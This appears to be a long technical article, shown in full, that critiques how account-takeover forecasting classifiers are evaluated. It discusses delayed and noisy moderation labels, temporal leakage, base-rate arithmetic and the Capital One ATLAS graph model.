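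| From testing: accounts with a flag in the training label window or earlier | The classifier should face victims it has not seen before | The scores describe a population without known repeat victims |

They applied the first two rules in full in only one experiment, which had a spare month of data before training. They describe that experiment's rule on new and dormant accounts in two ways. In one passage, an account must be more than two months old and have at least one month of activity, while in another it only needs a login during the spare month. Training began about a month after the spare month ended, so the second version would let in an account that was only about a month old by then.

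The rule on new accounts rests on the assumption that the service's other tools will soon catch a fake that becomes active. It would not remove a patient attacker's year-old fake that signs in every week. The rule also disadvantages people who seldom sign in, who already cause more false alarms in classifiers that compare logins with an account's history.

Repeat victims would benefit most from an early warning, and the service would have to score them in practice. Halawa and colleagues left them out of the test to keep the results conservative, since their earlier flags suggested that they were easier to predict.

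The stricter rules changed the scores only slightly. This is some evidence that fakes were not a large part of the training data, which is how Halawa and colleagues read it. It is weaker evidence about contamination, because an account could pass every one of these rules even if a thief had entered it three weeks before its first flag.

### Why an unflagged account is not a proven negative

When the label window closes, every remaining account without a flag becomes a negative example. In the worked example with a one-week buffer, these include D, which the service flagged four days too late, F, which it never flagged, and E, whose owner lost the account nine days after the window closed. E's label is correct in that no flag came in time, but E's owner may have had the habits that the classifier was supposed to find.

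*Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, a 2024 study of fraud detection, distinguishes labels that arrive immediately, after a finite delay, or never. The last two are hard to tell apart. On day 21, for example, accounts D and F look the same, and the engineer cannot know which one will get a flag if the service waits.

A longer label window turns some of these false negatives into positives, but the classifier then learns from older behaviour. An engineer could instead correct for the missing flags. For example, if 60% of flags usually arrive within a month, the engineer can scale up the number seen after a month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cautions that this correction assumes the speed of reporting stays the same, and that cases reported early may differ from the rest. A hijacked account that sends spam is probably flagged sooner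 than one where the thief only reads the owner's mail.

*Drift or Immaturity?* (2026) compared several ways of handling groups of cases whose outcomes were still incomplete, including counting only the events so far, leaving out recent groups and modelling the delay. In data from a crisis, all the corrections it tested still produced estimates 1.3 to 1.6 times too low. A sudden wave of takeovers could cause a similar problem for a service, because the usual reporting pattern may not hold just when the correction matters most.

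The service's own response to an alarm can also prevent a flag. If the service asks for a second factor, a thief with the password may fail to get in, and the useful alarm then counts as a mistake because no flag follows. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, describe a similar problem in lending. Lenders learn whether an applicant repays only if they accept the application, so the model's decisions determine which labels exist. Halawa and colleagues tested on past data, so their alarms could not prevent takeovers, but a service that retrained on flags collected after launch would face this problem.

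Prati and de Faria propose counting an unlabeled case as partly positive and partly negative, according to the classifier's own probabilities, until its label arrives. An account with a 20% score would count as 0.2 of a positive. How well this works depends on how closely those probabilities match real frequencies. In their tests on real data, the method recovered recall in some settings but only partly corrected precision.

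### Keeping the future out of the data

*KONTOGRAPH* (2026), which describes an anti-money-laundering system, notes that leakage typically produces excellent test results, then a failure in use that nobody notices at first. Leakage can be hard to spot because a table of features rarely shows when each value became known. Unlike a login count, a verified mobile number may have no obvious date. If a service stores only the current value, an owner who verified a number while recovering a hijacked account will appear to have had a verified number all along. Similarly, if an engineer looks up an internet address's reputation score today, the score may include attacks that happened after the login.

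The simplest protection is to store each value with the date it became available and to build every row only from values available at the time. KONTOGRAPH's developers checked their system for this using property-based testing, in which a program generates many cases and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Their rule was that no feature may depend on later information. The tests found errors that human reviewers had missed, although the system ran on simulated payments.

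#### Splitting the data by date

Researchers often divide their examples at random into a training set and a test set. When the data change over time, this means a classifier can be trained on examples from June and tested on examples from May. *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, requires every training example to be older than every test example. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that random and time-ordered splits measure different things, and that only a time-ordered split measures what a service needs to know when it puts a classifier into use. For takeovers, a random split tests whether the classifier can recognise victims of the same phishing campaigns it trained on, while a time-ordered split tests whether it can also recognise victims of next month's campaigns.

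A model can score much lower on a later test period than on validation data. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports that AUC fell from 0.977 to 0.853, and average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, fell from 0.925 to 0.537. Fraud was rarer in the later period, which may explain part of the fall in average precision, because precision depends on the base rate. AUC does not depend on the base rate in the same way, so its fall suggests that the fraud, or the legitimate activity around it, had also become harder to recognise.

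#### Dating the labels

Training examples from before the test period can still have labels that were assigned later. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, tested this on 1.1 million program files submitted to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. Antivirus products often miss a new threat and recognise it later. Miller and colleagues retrained a classifier every week and tested it on the following week's files, comparing training labels from scans available at the time with labels from scans made months later.

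| Training labels | Malware found at a 0.5% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Available at the time | 72% |
| Obtained months later | 91% |

The later labels were more accurate, but a real service could not have had them when it trained the classifier. Miller and colleagues therefore require both the training examples and their labels to predate the test data. The window scheme meets both requirements. In the timeline above, the last training flag is from day 21 and the test data window opens on day 22.

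The mistake is easy to make because researchers usually collect labels once, long after the events. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) found that most malware studies used a single snapshot of scan results, although products took about 19 days to detect most threats in the samples it examined. Botacin and Gomes also criticise malware research for assuming that correct labels are available without delay, in *Towards more realistic evaluations*.

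Cleaning the data can bring back the same fault. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) uses the term "selective snooping" for removing examples based on information that would not be available in practice. Suppose a researcher tests a classifier with a prediction date of day 28 and has flags up to day 118. Removing every account flagged by day 118 from the training negatives would make them cleaner and would probably improve the results. But on day 28 the service could have removed only the accounts already flagged, such as D, which was flagged on day 25.

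The date on a label may be wrong. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026) examined a benchmark in which each label summarises the interactions of one entity, such as a user, over some period. It describes a check that recomputes the summary for many possible periods to find the one that matches the label. That period may differ from the documented one. Moderators' flags do not summarise interactions in this way, so the check would not work on them directly. But an engineer should still find out whether a flag's date is the day of the suspicious act, the day a moderator decided or the day the list was compiled.

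#### When later events are allowed

Whether using later events counts as leakage depends on when the service has to decide. Nguyen and colleagues studied card payments that investigators review after the payment has gone through. More than 90% of the cards in their data had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, when most of the compromised cards had not yet been blocked. A classifier could therefore use some later payments without leakage. On a dataset of over 30 million transactions, a neural network given the payments before and after the one in question did better than one given only the earlier payments. A login classifier that runs overnight could likewise use what happened in the hours after a login, but one that decides whether to admit the user could not.

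### A graph model that uses only known labels

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues built the rule about label dates into the features of a takeover detector for the US bank Capital One. The model, ATLAS (September 2025), scores online sessions in which a customer attempts a high-risk transaction, such as transferring money. Because it is meant to detect takeovers in progress, its features should include the attacker's behaviour, and it needs no buffer. It must still avoid time leakage, because one of its main inputs is whether earlier sessions were fraudulent.

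#### The graph

Each session is a node in a graph. If two sessions share an account, a device or an internet address, an arrow runs from the earlier one to the later one, so information passes only forwards in time. To keep the graph manageable, each arrow covers at most T days, and each session keeps arrows from at most K recent sessions for each type of shared identifier.

A session u gets its label at time τᵤ, when the bank has settled whether it was fraud. For a later linked session v at time tᵥ, the model uses that label only if τᵤ ≤ tᵥ.

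Suppose a customer signs in from a tablet on 20 November, and the bank has seen three earlier sessions from that tablet:

| Earlier session | Outcome | Date the bank settled it | Usable on 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Fraud | 25 October | Yes |
| 5 November | Fraud | 2 December | No |
| 10 November | Not fraud | 18 November | Yes |

The model computes four features from the usable labels: the number of labels (2), the number of frauds (1), the share of frauds (1/2) and whether there was any fraud (yes). If an engineer built the training data in January without the date rule, the share would be 2/3, and the classifier would learn to rely on information it would not have once deployed.

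The model selects the K most recent linked sessions before discarding those without a settled label, so it can miss older sessions that have one. On a busy office network, the K most recent sessions may all be from the same morning and have no labels yet, even if the bank confirmed several frauds from that address last month.

The four label features and the session's ordinary features are inputs to a GraphSAGE neural network, which combines each node's features with an average of its neighbours' features. The network samples a limited number of neighbours, which keeps scoring fast enough for live use. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also tried treating the three types of link separately and weighting neighbours by importance, but these additions helped little.

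#### Results

The graph had more than 100 million sessions and about a billion links. The researchers trained on eight months of data, validated on the next two and tested on the following five. They compared the graph network with the bank's existing model, which scored each session separately using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The table gives the AUC for two parts of the product, which the bank did not identify.

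| Model | Overall | Segment 1 | Segment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.7983 | 0.7888 | 0.8245 |
| Graph network | 0.8227 | 0.8159 | 0.8382 |
| Graph network with known labels | 0.8446 | 0.8392 | 0.8545 |

The paper's headline gain of 6.38% is the relative improvement in Segment 1. Overall, AUC rose by 0.046, or 5.8%, with about half of the gain coming from the graph network and half from the known labels. XGBoost was not tested with the four label features, although they are plain numbers that would fit in its table. Some of the gain may therefore not require a graph network.

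AUC rose steadily with more history, as the researchers increased K from 1 to 10 sessions and T from 1 to 120 days. This may be partly because longer periods give the bank more time to settle earlier cases, though having data from more sessions would also help the model.

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues also report that the model reduced customer friction, such as extra identity checks, by more than 50%. They give no table or threshold for this figure and do not disclose the base rate, so readers cannot calculate how many customers the bank would challenge for each takeover it stopped.

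The Capital One paper is less explicit about the labels the network learns to predict than about those it uses as features. It doesn't explain when an unreported session counts as settled, or whether every training label had to be known before the test period began. The two validation months between training and testing would have given many late labels time to arrive. At Ant International, about 86% of the known fraud reports arrived within 60 days, but Capital One's delays may be different.

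## What a login-only classifier achieved

Halawa and colleagues ran their forecasts on data from hundreds of millions of users, covering the 118 days from 1 September to 27 December 2016. They trained the random forest using only the 13 login features as inputs and the service's flags as labels.

Before training, the researchers discarded most of the unflagged accounts, a step called undersampling, so that the forest would not learn to label every account as unflagged. They kept the full set of accounts for testing, so the scores reflect how rare flags were. On a test set with equal numbers of flagged and unflagged accounts, the main result below would have had a precision of 99% instead of 18%, with the same recall and false positive rate.

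### The four experiments

| Experiment | Purpose | Data, buffer and label windows | Test data window | Longest horizon | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | Choose the forest's settings | 7 days each | 7 days | 90 days | 0.928 |
| Repeat | Try the same settings on new data | 7 days each | 7 days | 30 days | 0.910 |
| Strict | Leave out inactive accounts and those with earlier flags | 7 days each | 7 days | 30 days | 0.922 |
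| Long windows | Use more data and a longer buffer | 21 days each | 21 days | 34 days | 0.947 |

Each AUC is for the shortest horizon in its experiment, which was 21 days with long windows and 7 days otherwise, so the 0.947 is not strictly comparable with the other values. The tuning experiment might have overstated the forest's performance, because the forest's settings were chosen on the same data. Performance fell only slightly in the repeat, which Halawa and colleagues take as a sign that the forest had not simply learned patterns specific to September.

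The four tests are not independent. All four used the same service, the last three all used flags from late November and December, and the strict experiment was the repeat with some accounts removed.

The next table gives precision and then recall, in per cent, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Experiment | 7 days | 21 days | 30 days | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 6.38 / 46.87 | 19.79 / 45.81 | 20.14 / 43.81 | 24.99 / 31.02 (90 days) |
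| Repeat | 3.78 / 41.26 | 18.18 / 46.82 | 19.98 / 42.28 | Not tested |
| Strict | 3.18 / 42.96 | 16.58 / 57.32 | 18.33 / 50.62 | Not tested |
| Long windows | Not tested | 10.64 / 57.42 | 11.68 / 48.96 | 12.34 / 48.13 (34 days) |

At a threshold of 0.9, the forest raised far fewer alarms:

| Experiment | Precision / recall, shortest horizon | Precision / recall, longest horizon | False positive rate, longest horizon |
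|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 12.92 / 0.47 | 33.99 / 0.20 | 0.0018% |
| Repeat | 7.11 / 13.15 | 35.96 / 12.90 | 0.052% |
| Strict | 6.91 / 15.57 | 35.33 / 16.29 | 0.065% |
| Long windows | 26.19 / 14.45 | 28.47 / 11.36 | 0.042% |

Only about a third of the accounts that scored above the 0.9 threshold received a flag within a month. The scores overstate the chance of a flag because undersampling made flags look much more common in training than they were. At this threshold, the classifier found less than 1% of the targets in the tuning experiment but 13% in the repeat, which used the same settings. A service would therefore need to choose its threshold again each time it retrained the forest. Halawa and colleagues report in their summary a false positive rate below 0.01% at this threshold, but only the tuning experiment achieved that.

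### The main result and its base rate

The result that Halawa and colleagues emphasise is from the strict experiment, with a 30-day horizon and a threshold of 0.5. Precision was 18.33%, recall was 50.62% and the false positive rate was 0.49%. They do not report how many accounts the service flagged, but these three figures are enough to calculate the base rate. Rearranging the formula for precision gives:

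base rate / (1 − base rate) = (precision × false positive rate) / (recall × (1 − precision))

= (0.1833 × 0.0049) / (0.5062 × 0.8167) = 0.00217

The base rate is therefore about 0.22%. The strict experiment's figures at a threshold of 0.9 give the same answer. For every 100,000 accounts, the result looks like this:

| | First flag within 30 days | No flag within 30 days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
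| Alarm | 110 | 489 | 599 |
| No alarm | 107 | 99,294 | 99,401 |
| Total | 217 | 99,783 | 100,000 |

If the service had picked 599 accounts at random, only one or two would have received a flag. The forest's precision was about 84 times the base rate, even though the method mostly counts logins and places.

The classifier's accuracy was 99.4%, but a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.8%. The highest accuracy in any experiment was 99.92%, reached in the tuning experiment at a threshold of 0.9, where the forest found fewer than one target in 200.

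The base rate also explains why the experiment with long windows had the highest AUC but the lowest precision at a threshold of 0.5. Its scores imply that only about 0.14% of test accounts received a flag within 30 days, compared with 0.22% in the strict experiment. Precision was about 85 times the base rate in both experiments. The base rate may be lower with long windows because a three-week data window includes more people who rarely sign in, and who may be less likely to get a flag.

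*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because the true rate is rarely known exactly. At the main result's recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 2% if 0.02% of accounts received flags, and 68% if 2% did.

According to the abstract of *An Early Warning System for Suspicious Accounts* (Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues, 2017), the system predicted about one in five of the accounts later flagged. In the 2018 paper, the system found about half of the flagged accounts, and about one in five of its alarms was correct. The earlier version may have used a different threshold, but it seems more likely that the 2017 abstract reports precision as if it were recall.

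### Why precision rises with the horizon

In the tuning experiment, precision rose from 6.38% with a 7-day horizon to 19.79% with a 21-day horizon. Halawa and colleagues suggest that some account owners lack the ability or interest to resist phishing and similar tricks. A longer horizon gives attackers more time to deceive these owners, so some alarms that would count as false at 7 days are correct by day 21.

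Most of the rise is arithmetic, however. The forest raises its alarms once, when the test data window closes, so their number stays the same for every horizon. But the number of flagged accounts can only grow:

precision = recall × (accounts flagged within the horizon) / (alarms)

If recall stays constant, precision grows exactly as fast as the number of flagged accounts. The reported precision and recall give that growth for the tuning experiment:

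| Horizon | Precision | Recall | Flagged accounts, relative to 7 days | Precision divided by base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 6.38% | 46.87% | 1.0 | 84 |
| 21 days | 19.79% | 45.81% | 3.2 | 83 |
| 30 days | 20.14% | 43.81% | 3.4 | 79 |
| 90 days | 24.99% | 31.02% | 5.9 | 56 |

Lengthening the prediction window from 7 to 21 days increased the number of flagged accounts by a factor of 3.2 and precision by a factor of 3.1. Random alarms would also have become about three times as precise, going from 0.08% to 0.24%. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (Handler, Feied and Gillam, 2021) describes the same effect in hospital alarms, where a longer prediction window makes the predicted event more common.

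The forest's lasting advantage over random selection is evidence that some owners are especially vulnerable, but the rise in precision is not. That advantage hardly changed for three weeks, and the accounts the forest picked kept receiving flags at a much higher rate than others long after the data window had closed.

### Forecasting takeovers or detecting them

In training, the buffer removes many accounts that an attacker already controlled during the data window. The test has no buffer, so detecting an existing takeover can count as a successful forecast.

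Suppose a thief breaks into the Leeds account on the last Saturday of the test data window and logs in from two new cities, and the service flags the account the following Tuesday. The thief's logins raise the number of locations, the forest's most important feature, and help trigger an alarm. The alarm counts as correct, but it didn't predict the takeover, which had already happened.

If most of the correct alarms were for accounts already taken over during the data window, recall should be highest for accounts flagged soon after the window and drop quickly for those flagged later. Only 10% of flags came more than a week after the last login. This gap probably understates how long thieves went unnoticed, but it suggests that few of the accounts flagged in the second and third weeks had already been taken over during the window.

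Recall can be calculated separately for each period from the published scores. In the strict experiment, for every 10,000 alarms, 1,658 were correct by day 21 and 1,833 by day 30. Dividing these counts by recall gives about 2,890 flagged accounts by day 21 and 3,620 by day 30. The forest found 175 of the roughly 730 accounts first flagged between days 22 and 30, or 24%.

| Experiment | First flag on days 1–7 | Days 8–21 | Days 22–30 |
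|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 47% | 45% | 13% |
| Repeat | 41% | 49% | 21% |
| Strict | 43% | 62% | 24% |
| Long windows | 57% for days 1–21 together | | 20% |

Recall did not fall after the first week in two of the three experiments that can measure such a drop, and it barely fell in the third. This suggests that the forest had detected a lasting feature of the accounts rather than a brief burst of logins by thieves.

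The forest might have learned the owners' habits, as Halawa and colleagues believe. Someone who travels widely, uses many networks and forgets passwords will probably still do so three weeks later. But a fake account that its maker runs the same way every week would also have lasting traits, as would an account that a hijacker had used for a month. The forest could also have learned some of the rules by which the service assigns flags.

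The sharp drop after day 21 is harder to explain by owners' habits, which should not change much in the fourth week. Halawa and colleagues suggest that recall fails to grow with the horizon because new attacks affect kinds of users that the forest was not trained on. That might explain the drop too. We would also expect a drop if many of the alarms were for accounts that attackers already controlled, and the service usually noticed such accounts within three weeks. The drop appears in late October as well as December, so the Christmas holidays cannot be the only cause.

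The main result overstates how well the forest predicts a month ahead, because most of the accounts it found were flagged within three weeks. If the test had included a three-week buffer and counted only flags on days 22–30, precision in the strict experiment would have been about 2%. That is still 48 times the base rate for those nine days, and the other experiments range from 28 to 55 times. Some of this advantage is probably real forecasting, but it is impossible to tell how much without the dates of the takeovers.

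#### A test that would separate the two

A better test would report recall by lead time, the time between the prediction and the event. *TEDDY* (2026), a model that predicts children's diagnoses from their medical histories, does this in six bands, from the same day to more than two years. Its developers also repeat the analysis with a fixed group of patients, because each band can contain different patients, which alone can make a model look better or worse.

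For takeovers, the lead time should end when the attacker first logs in, since the flag may come much later. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (2020) offers a way to estimate that date. It compares each login's location and browser with those of the owner's earlier logins, then uses a set of rules to decide which logins were the attacker's. The rules attributed at least one login to an attacker in 653 of 989 compromised accounts.

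A service could apply such rules to the test accounts and sort those it later flagged into two groups:

- If the first attacker login came after the test data window closed, a correct alarm was a forecast.
- If it came earlier, a correct alarm was a detection.

High recall in the first group would support the idea that some owners' habits make them easy victims. If recall were high only in the second group, the forest would mainly be a detector.

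If the rules worked as well as they did in 2020, they would leave about a third of the accounts undated. They also assume that the attacker was not active more than a month before detection, so they could label an attacker's earlier logins as the owner's. They would probably make the most mistakes with people who use many locations and browsers, whom the forest is also most likely to flag. Investigators would need to check a sample by hand and exclude fake accounts.

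### What a service could do with such alarms

Whichever reading is right, the alarms could help a service decide where to look first. If its investigators can review only 599 of every 100,000 accounts, they will find far more future flags by following the alarms than by choosing at random. Halawa and colleagues make this argument themselves, and suggest several other uses:

- asking for a CAPTCHA when someone signs in to a vulnerable account
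- limiting how many messages such an account can send, to slow the spread of phishing
- holding back suspicious messages to vulnerable users until other people have had time to report them
- comparing how vulnerable and other users respond to the same sender, to find the source of an attack

Halawa, Beznosov and colleagues did not study these defences in depth. Their 2016 paper *Harvesting the Low-hanging Fruits* argues that identifying vulnerable users, even imperfectly, would be useful. It cites work on a social network in which a weaker prediction of victims still improved the detection of fake accounts.

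Extra checks at sign-in are probably the best fit. They can stop a thief who has the password, and an owner who is checked unnecessarily loses only a little time. Banks consider using such checks at much lower precision. In an October 2026 study, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues examined high-risk bank sessions, of which less than 0.1% were fraudulent. They report that the bank's existing model would have to flag 9.7% of sessions for extra checks to catch half the fraud, while their new model would flag 5.4%. Even with the new model, fewer than one check in 100 would involve a thief. However, those models look for takeovers in progress, so a successful check prevents a loss immediately. Acting on a forecast may require weeks of extra checks before any thief arrives.

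The alarms do not justify suspending accounts. More than four of every five were wrong, so a service with 200 million users that suspended every account with an alarm would lock out nearly a million people whose accounts would not receive a flag that month. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would still produce almost two wrong suspensions for each correct one. If the forecast works as intended, even a correct alarm identifies an owner who has done nothing wrong and still controls the account. Ghantasala and colleagues recommend human approval before a system restricts access because of an unexplained anomaly, since blocking a legitimate user does real harm.

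Precision and recall also don't measure how early an alarm comes. An alarm three weeks before a takeover gives the owner time to set up a second factor, while one a day before the flag may be too late to prevent anything. Both count equally in Halawa and colleagues' scores. Handler and colleagues propose weighting each prediction by how useful it is at the time, and suggest suppressing repeated alarms about the same event, which would matter for a service that ran the forecast every week.

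### Later work

No other service appears to have published a repeat of this forecast. Halawa and colleagues presented the study at a conference in 2019. Halawa's 2023 dissertation, *On paradigm shifts*, develops the case for defences centred on vulnerable users, but it also relies on four months of production data from hundreds of millions of users, so it does not show whether the result holds at another service or in another year.

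Zheng, Yuan and Wu (2019), in *SAFE*, tried to detect fraudulent users before platforms suspended them. Like Halawa and colleagues, they knew when a platform had acted against a user but not when the fraud began. Their neural network processes a user's actions in order and estimates the risk at each step, and they changed its training objective to favour early detection. It did better than earlier methods on two real datasets. But the network looks for signs of fraud already under way, so the study does not test whether an honest owner's habits can predict a future takeover.

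Recent work on takeovers, including the two bank models by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, also concentrates on detection. Login data alone can be weak evidence of a takeover. In Ghantasala and colleagues' 2026 test on the Los Alamos data, the detector raised about ten alerts a day and found 12% of the days on which the red team had used an account. Only 4.6% of the alerts were correct, though that was about ten times the base rate. These results are only loosely comparable with the 2016 forecast, because the red team was a few skilled testers, while the service's flags covered everything from spam to fake accounts.

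## How moderation flags are made and how their errors distort a classifier

The scores in the 2016 study measure agreement with the service's flags, so their usefulness depends on how the service made those flags and how often the flags were wrong.

### One list from many sources

Each day, the service that Halawa and colleagues studied merged several sources into a single list of suspicious accounts:

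- decisions by human content moderators
- manual reports from the company's own teams
- reports from users
- clustering programs, which group similar accounts and look for anomalies
- regression models that score accounts for signs of spamming

An account could enter the list for actions such as sending spam, or for resembling accounts that already had flags. A login from a blacklisted network could be enough. Halawa and colleagues had the daily list and a general description of the system, but they did not know its inner workings or the reason for any flag, and they could not tell a hijacked account from a fake one.

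*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar mixture in the labels for a classifier of abusive accounts at Facebook. More than half of the automatic labels for abuse came from simple rules, such as sending friend requests too quickly or sharing links to known phishing sites. About 10% came from the signatures of attacks the company had already noticed, and user reports supplied the rest. When human reviewers checked random samples of these labels, they found 90% to 95% of them correct.

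That figure mostly describes fake accounts. Facebook's training data had about 30 million automatic labels for fakes and only 780,000 for hijacked accounts, roughly 2% of all abuse labels. The labels for hijacked accounts could have been much less accurate without changing the overall figure.

### Five kinds of flag error

| Error | Example | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | A thief reads the owner's mail for a year and nobody notices | A hijacked account becomes a negative example |
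| False | A moderator mistakes a charity's newsletter for spam | An ordinary account becomes a positive example |
| Late | The service notices a thief three weeks after the takeover | The thief's logins may pass for the owner's, or the account may become a negative example |
| No stated cause | The list includes both a hijacked account and a spammer's fake, with no reason for either flag | The classifier learns a mixture of the two |
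| Circular | A rule flags every account that logs in from a certain network, and the classifier uses networks as a feature | The classifier learns the rule |

The buffer window deals with some late flags. The other errors need different treatment, and one flag can have several of them.

When a flag has no stated cause, the resulting labelling error is easy to overlook because the flag itself may be correct. A spammer's fake account is suspicious, for example, but it is a wrong positive example for a classifier meant to find takeovers. With Facebook's mixture of labels, about 98% of the positive examples would be wrong in this sense even if every flag were justified. Halawa and colleagues considered the missing reasons a limited threat because they wanted only to predict flags. This is a fair defence of their predictions, but not of the hypothesis that some owners are easy victims, which depends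 on why each account was flagged.

Owners often receive no clear reason either, as Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* about suspensions of organisations and individuals on Instagram and Facebook. The Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has "due process concerns" about how the company handles account bans, according to Bell (2026) in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. An owner who does not know why an account was flagged will find the flag harder to contest, so a false flag is more likely to stay in the training data.

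### Evidence from removals and appeals

Platforms publish more about their mistakes in moderating posts than in moderating accounts. Meta asks reviewers to re-examine a sample of the posts it has removed. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may review the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the results for the first half of 2026.

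Other figures come from appeals. The European Commission counts appeals that EU users made to platforms. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, includes appeals by the company's users, some against account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers disputes that EU users took to an independent body.

| Source | Decisions examined | Share wrong or reversed |
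|---|---|---|
| Meta, Facebook | A sample of removed posts | About 9% |
| Meta, Instagram | A sample of removed posts | About 8% |
| European Commission | 165 million decisions that users appealed | 30% |
| Automattic | 8,288 user appeals, including duplicates | 42% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | Disputes in which it could review the content | 74% |

The large differences probably reflect selection more than the quality of moderation. People tend to appeal when they think they are in the right, and only the most determined go to an outside body. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. If 150 owners appeal and 90 of them win, the reversal rate is 60%, although only 10% of the suspensions were wrong. Some reversals also correct missed flags rather than false ones. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up as well as posts it removed, according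 to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

Outside bodies can rarely check account suspensions. Appeals Centre Europe found that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms could not or would not supply the content it needed to review the decision. By September 2026 it had seen some improvement from Meta, but users on all platforms still often did not get a meaningful result.

Meta's figures for posts come closest to a false-flag rate, the share of innocent accounts that get flagged. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), less than 1% of all posts were removed, and less than 0.1% were removed incorrectly. A rate that low could still make a large share of the labels wrong for a rarer offence. If a service wrongly flags 0.1% of its accounts and correctly flags 1%, about one flag in 11 is wrong. If it correctly flags only 0.1%, half are wrong.

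#### Mistakes in batches and on purpose

A single fault can produce thousands of false flags. A bug may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans on the chat platform Discord, starting in May 2026 (Washenko, *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May*, July 2026). In June 2026, Taiwan's digital ministry said that Meta had restored nearly 90% of the accounts it had recently suspended by mistake (Focus Taiwan, *90 percent of suspended social media accounts restored*, 2026).

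An engineer can delete reversed flags from the training data, but only those the service reversed before training. A classifier that Discord trained in June would have learned from the wrongful bans. If a batch of wrongly banned accounts shares a country, a classifier that uses location may also learn to score everyone who lives there as more suspicious.

Some mistaken flags are discovered only by luck. In November 2026, Google suspended a software developer's account with a message that a bot might have created it. The developer complained publicly, and Google restored the account after senior staff noticed, according to Ammon News' *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*. Without that attention, the account might have remained a positive example in the training data.

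People can also cause false flags deliberately. Activists have organised mass reporting campaigns to get Facebook to close pages they oppose. A service that counts reports without checking them will tend to flag accounts with the most determined opponents and miss harmful accounts whose followers like what they see. Xu and colleagues considered user reports too noisy to train a whole system on. The platform figures above do not separate mass reporting from other mistakes, so they do not show how often it succeeds.

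### Circular flags and the forecasting defence

Halawa and colleagues recognised that their forest might have learned the service's rules instead of the owners' habits. They considered this threat limited because the rules work in real time, while the forest predicts flags days or weeks ahead.

This argument does cover the simplest case, in which a rule flags every account that logs in from network N. An owner who uses N during the period the training data covers gets a flag the same day, so the engineer drops the account from the forest's training data.

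But the argument fails if the owner's habits persist. Suppose 0.5% of the networks people use are on the blacklist. An owner who uses one new network in the month after the data window has a 0.5% chance of a flag, while a sales representative who uses 20 has a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰). The sales representative probably used many networks during the data window too, so the forest can predict the flag from the number of networks, even though the rule always worked in real time and nobody stole the account.

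A service can also blacklist a network weeks after the data window ends and then flag accounts that have used it all along. Some flags came from moderators and users, who take time to notice a problem.

Halawa and colleagues note that their most important features are also the ones that services typically use to flag accounts after the fact. They take this as a sign that the same features can give early warning. But these features would also rank as most important if services had used them to assign the flags in the training data.

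If the list had included the reason for each flag, the researchers could have trained the forest on all the flags and then calculated recall separately for flags from network rules and flags from owners' complaints. Much higher recall for the network-rule flags would suggest that the forest had mainly learned those rules.

Xu and colleagues found a related problem in an experimental spam detector at Facebook. One of its features was whether a user had posted a link. Spammers in the training data posted links much more often than other users, so the model relied mostly on this feature and classified almost everyone who posted a link as abusive. The final system dropped all features of the account itself and instead used features of the people, groups and devices connected to it. A login classifier can't do the same if almost all its features describe the account's own logins.

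### The noise formula

The effect of missed and false flags can be calculated if their rates are constant. Let α be the flag coverage, the share of true targets that get a flag, and β the false-flag rate, the share of non-targets that get one. For an account with features x, the chance of a flag is:

P(flag | x) = P(flag | target, x) · P(target | x) + P(flag | not target, x) · (1 − P(target | x))

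If the chance of a flag depends only on whether the account is a target, and not on its features, then P(flag | target, x) is α and P(flag | not target, x) is β. Therefore:

P(flag | x) = α · P(target | x) + β · (1 − P(target | x))

P(flag | x) = β + (α − β) · P(target | x)

When α is greater than β, the chance of a flag rises linearly with the chance that the account is a target, so both put accounts in the same order. A classifier that estimates the chance of a flag correctly therefore ranks accounts as well as one trained on true labels. If α equals β, flags carry no information about which accounts are targets, and if α is less than β, the ranking is reversed.

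To raise an alarm whenever P(target | x) is above t, the service should set its threshold for the flag score at β + (α − β)t instead of t. With α = 60% and β = 0.1%, an account with a 50% chance of being a target has a flag score of only 0.30. If the service kept its threshold at 0.5, it would raise an alarm only for accounts with at least an 83% chance of being targets.

The formula applies to a classifier that has learned the chance of a flag perfectly. When the number of flags is limited, errors also make that chance harder to learn, so the ranking usually gets somewhat worse even when the error rates are constant.

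### An example with 2,000 takeovers

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which criminals have taken over 2,000, and again α = 60% and β = 0.1%.

| | Taken over | Not taken over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1,200 | 998 | 2,198 |
| No flag | 800 | 997,002 | 997,802 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

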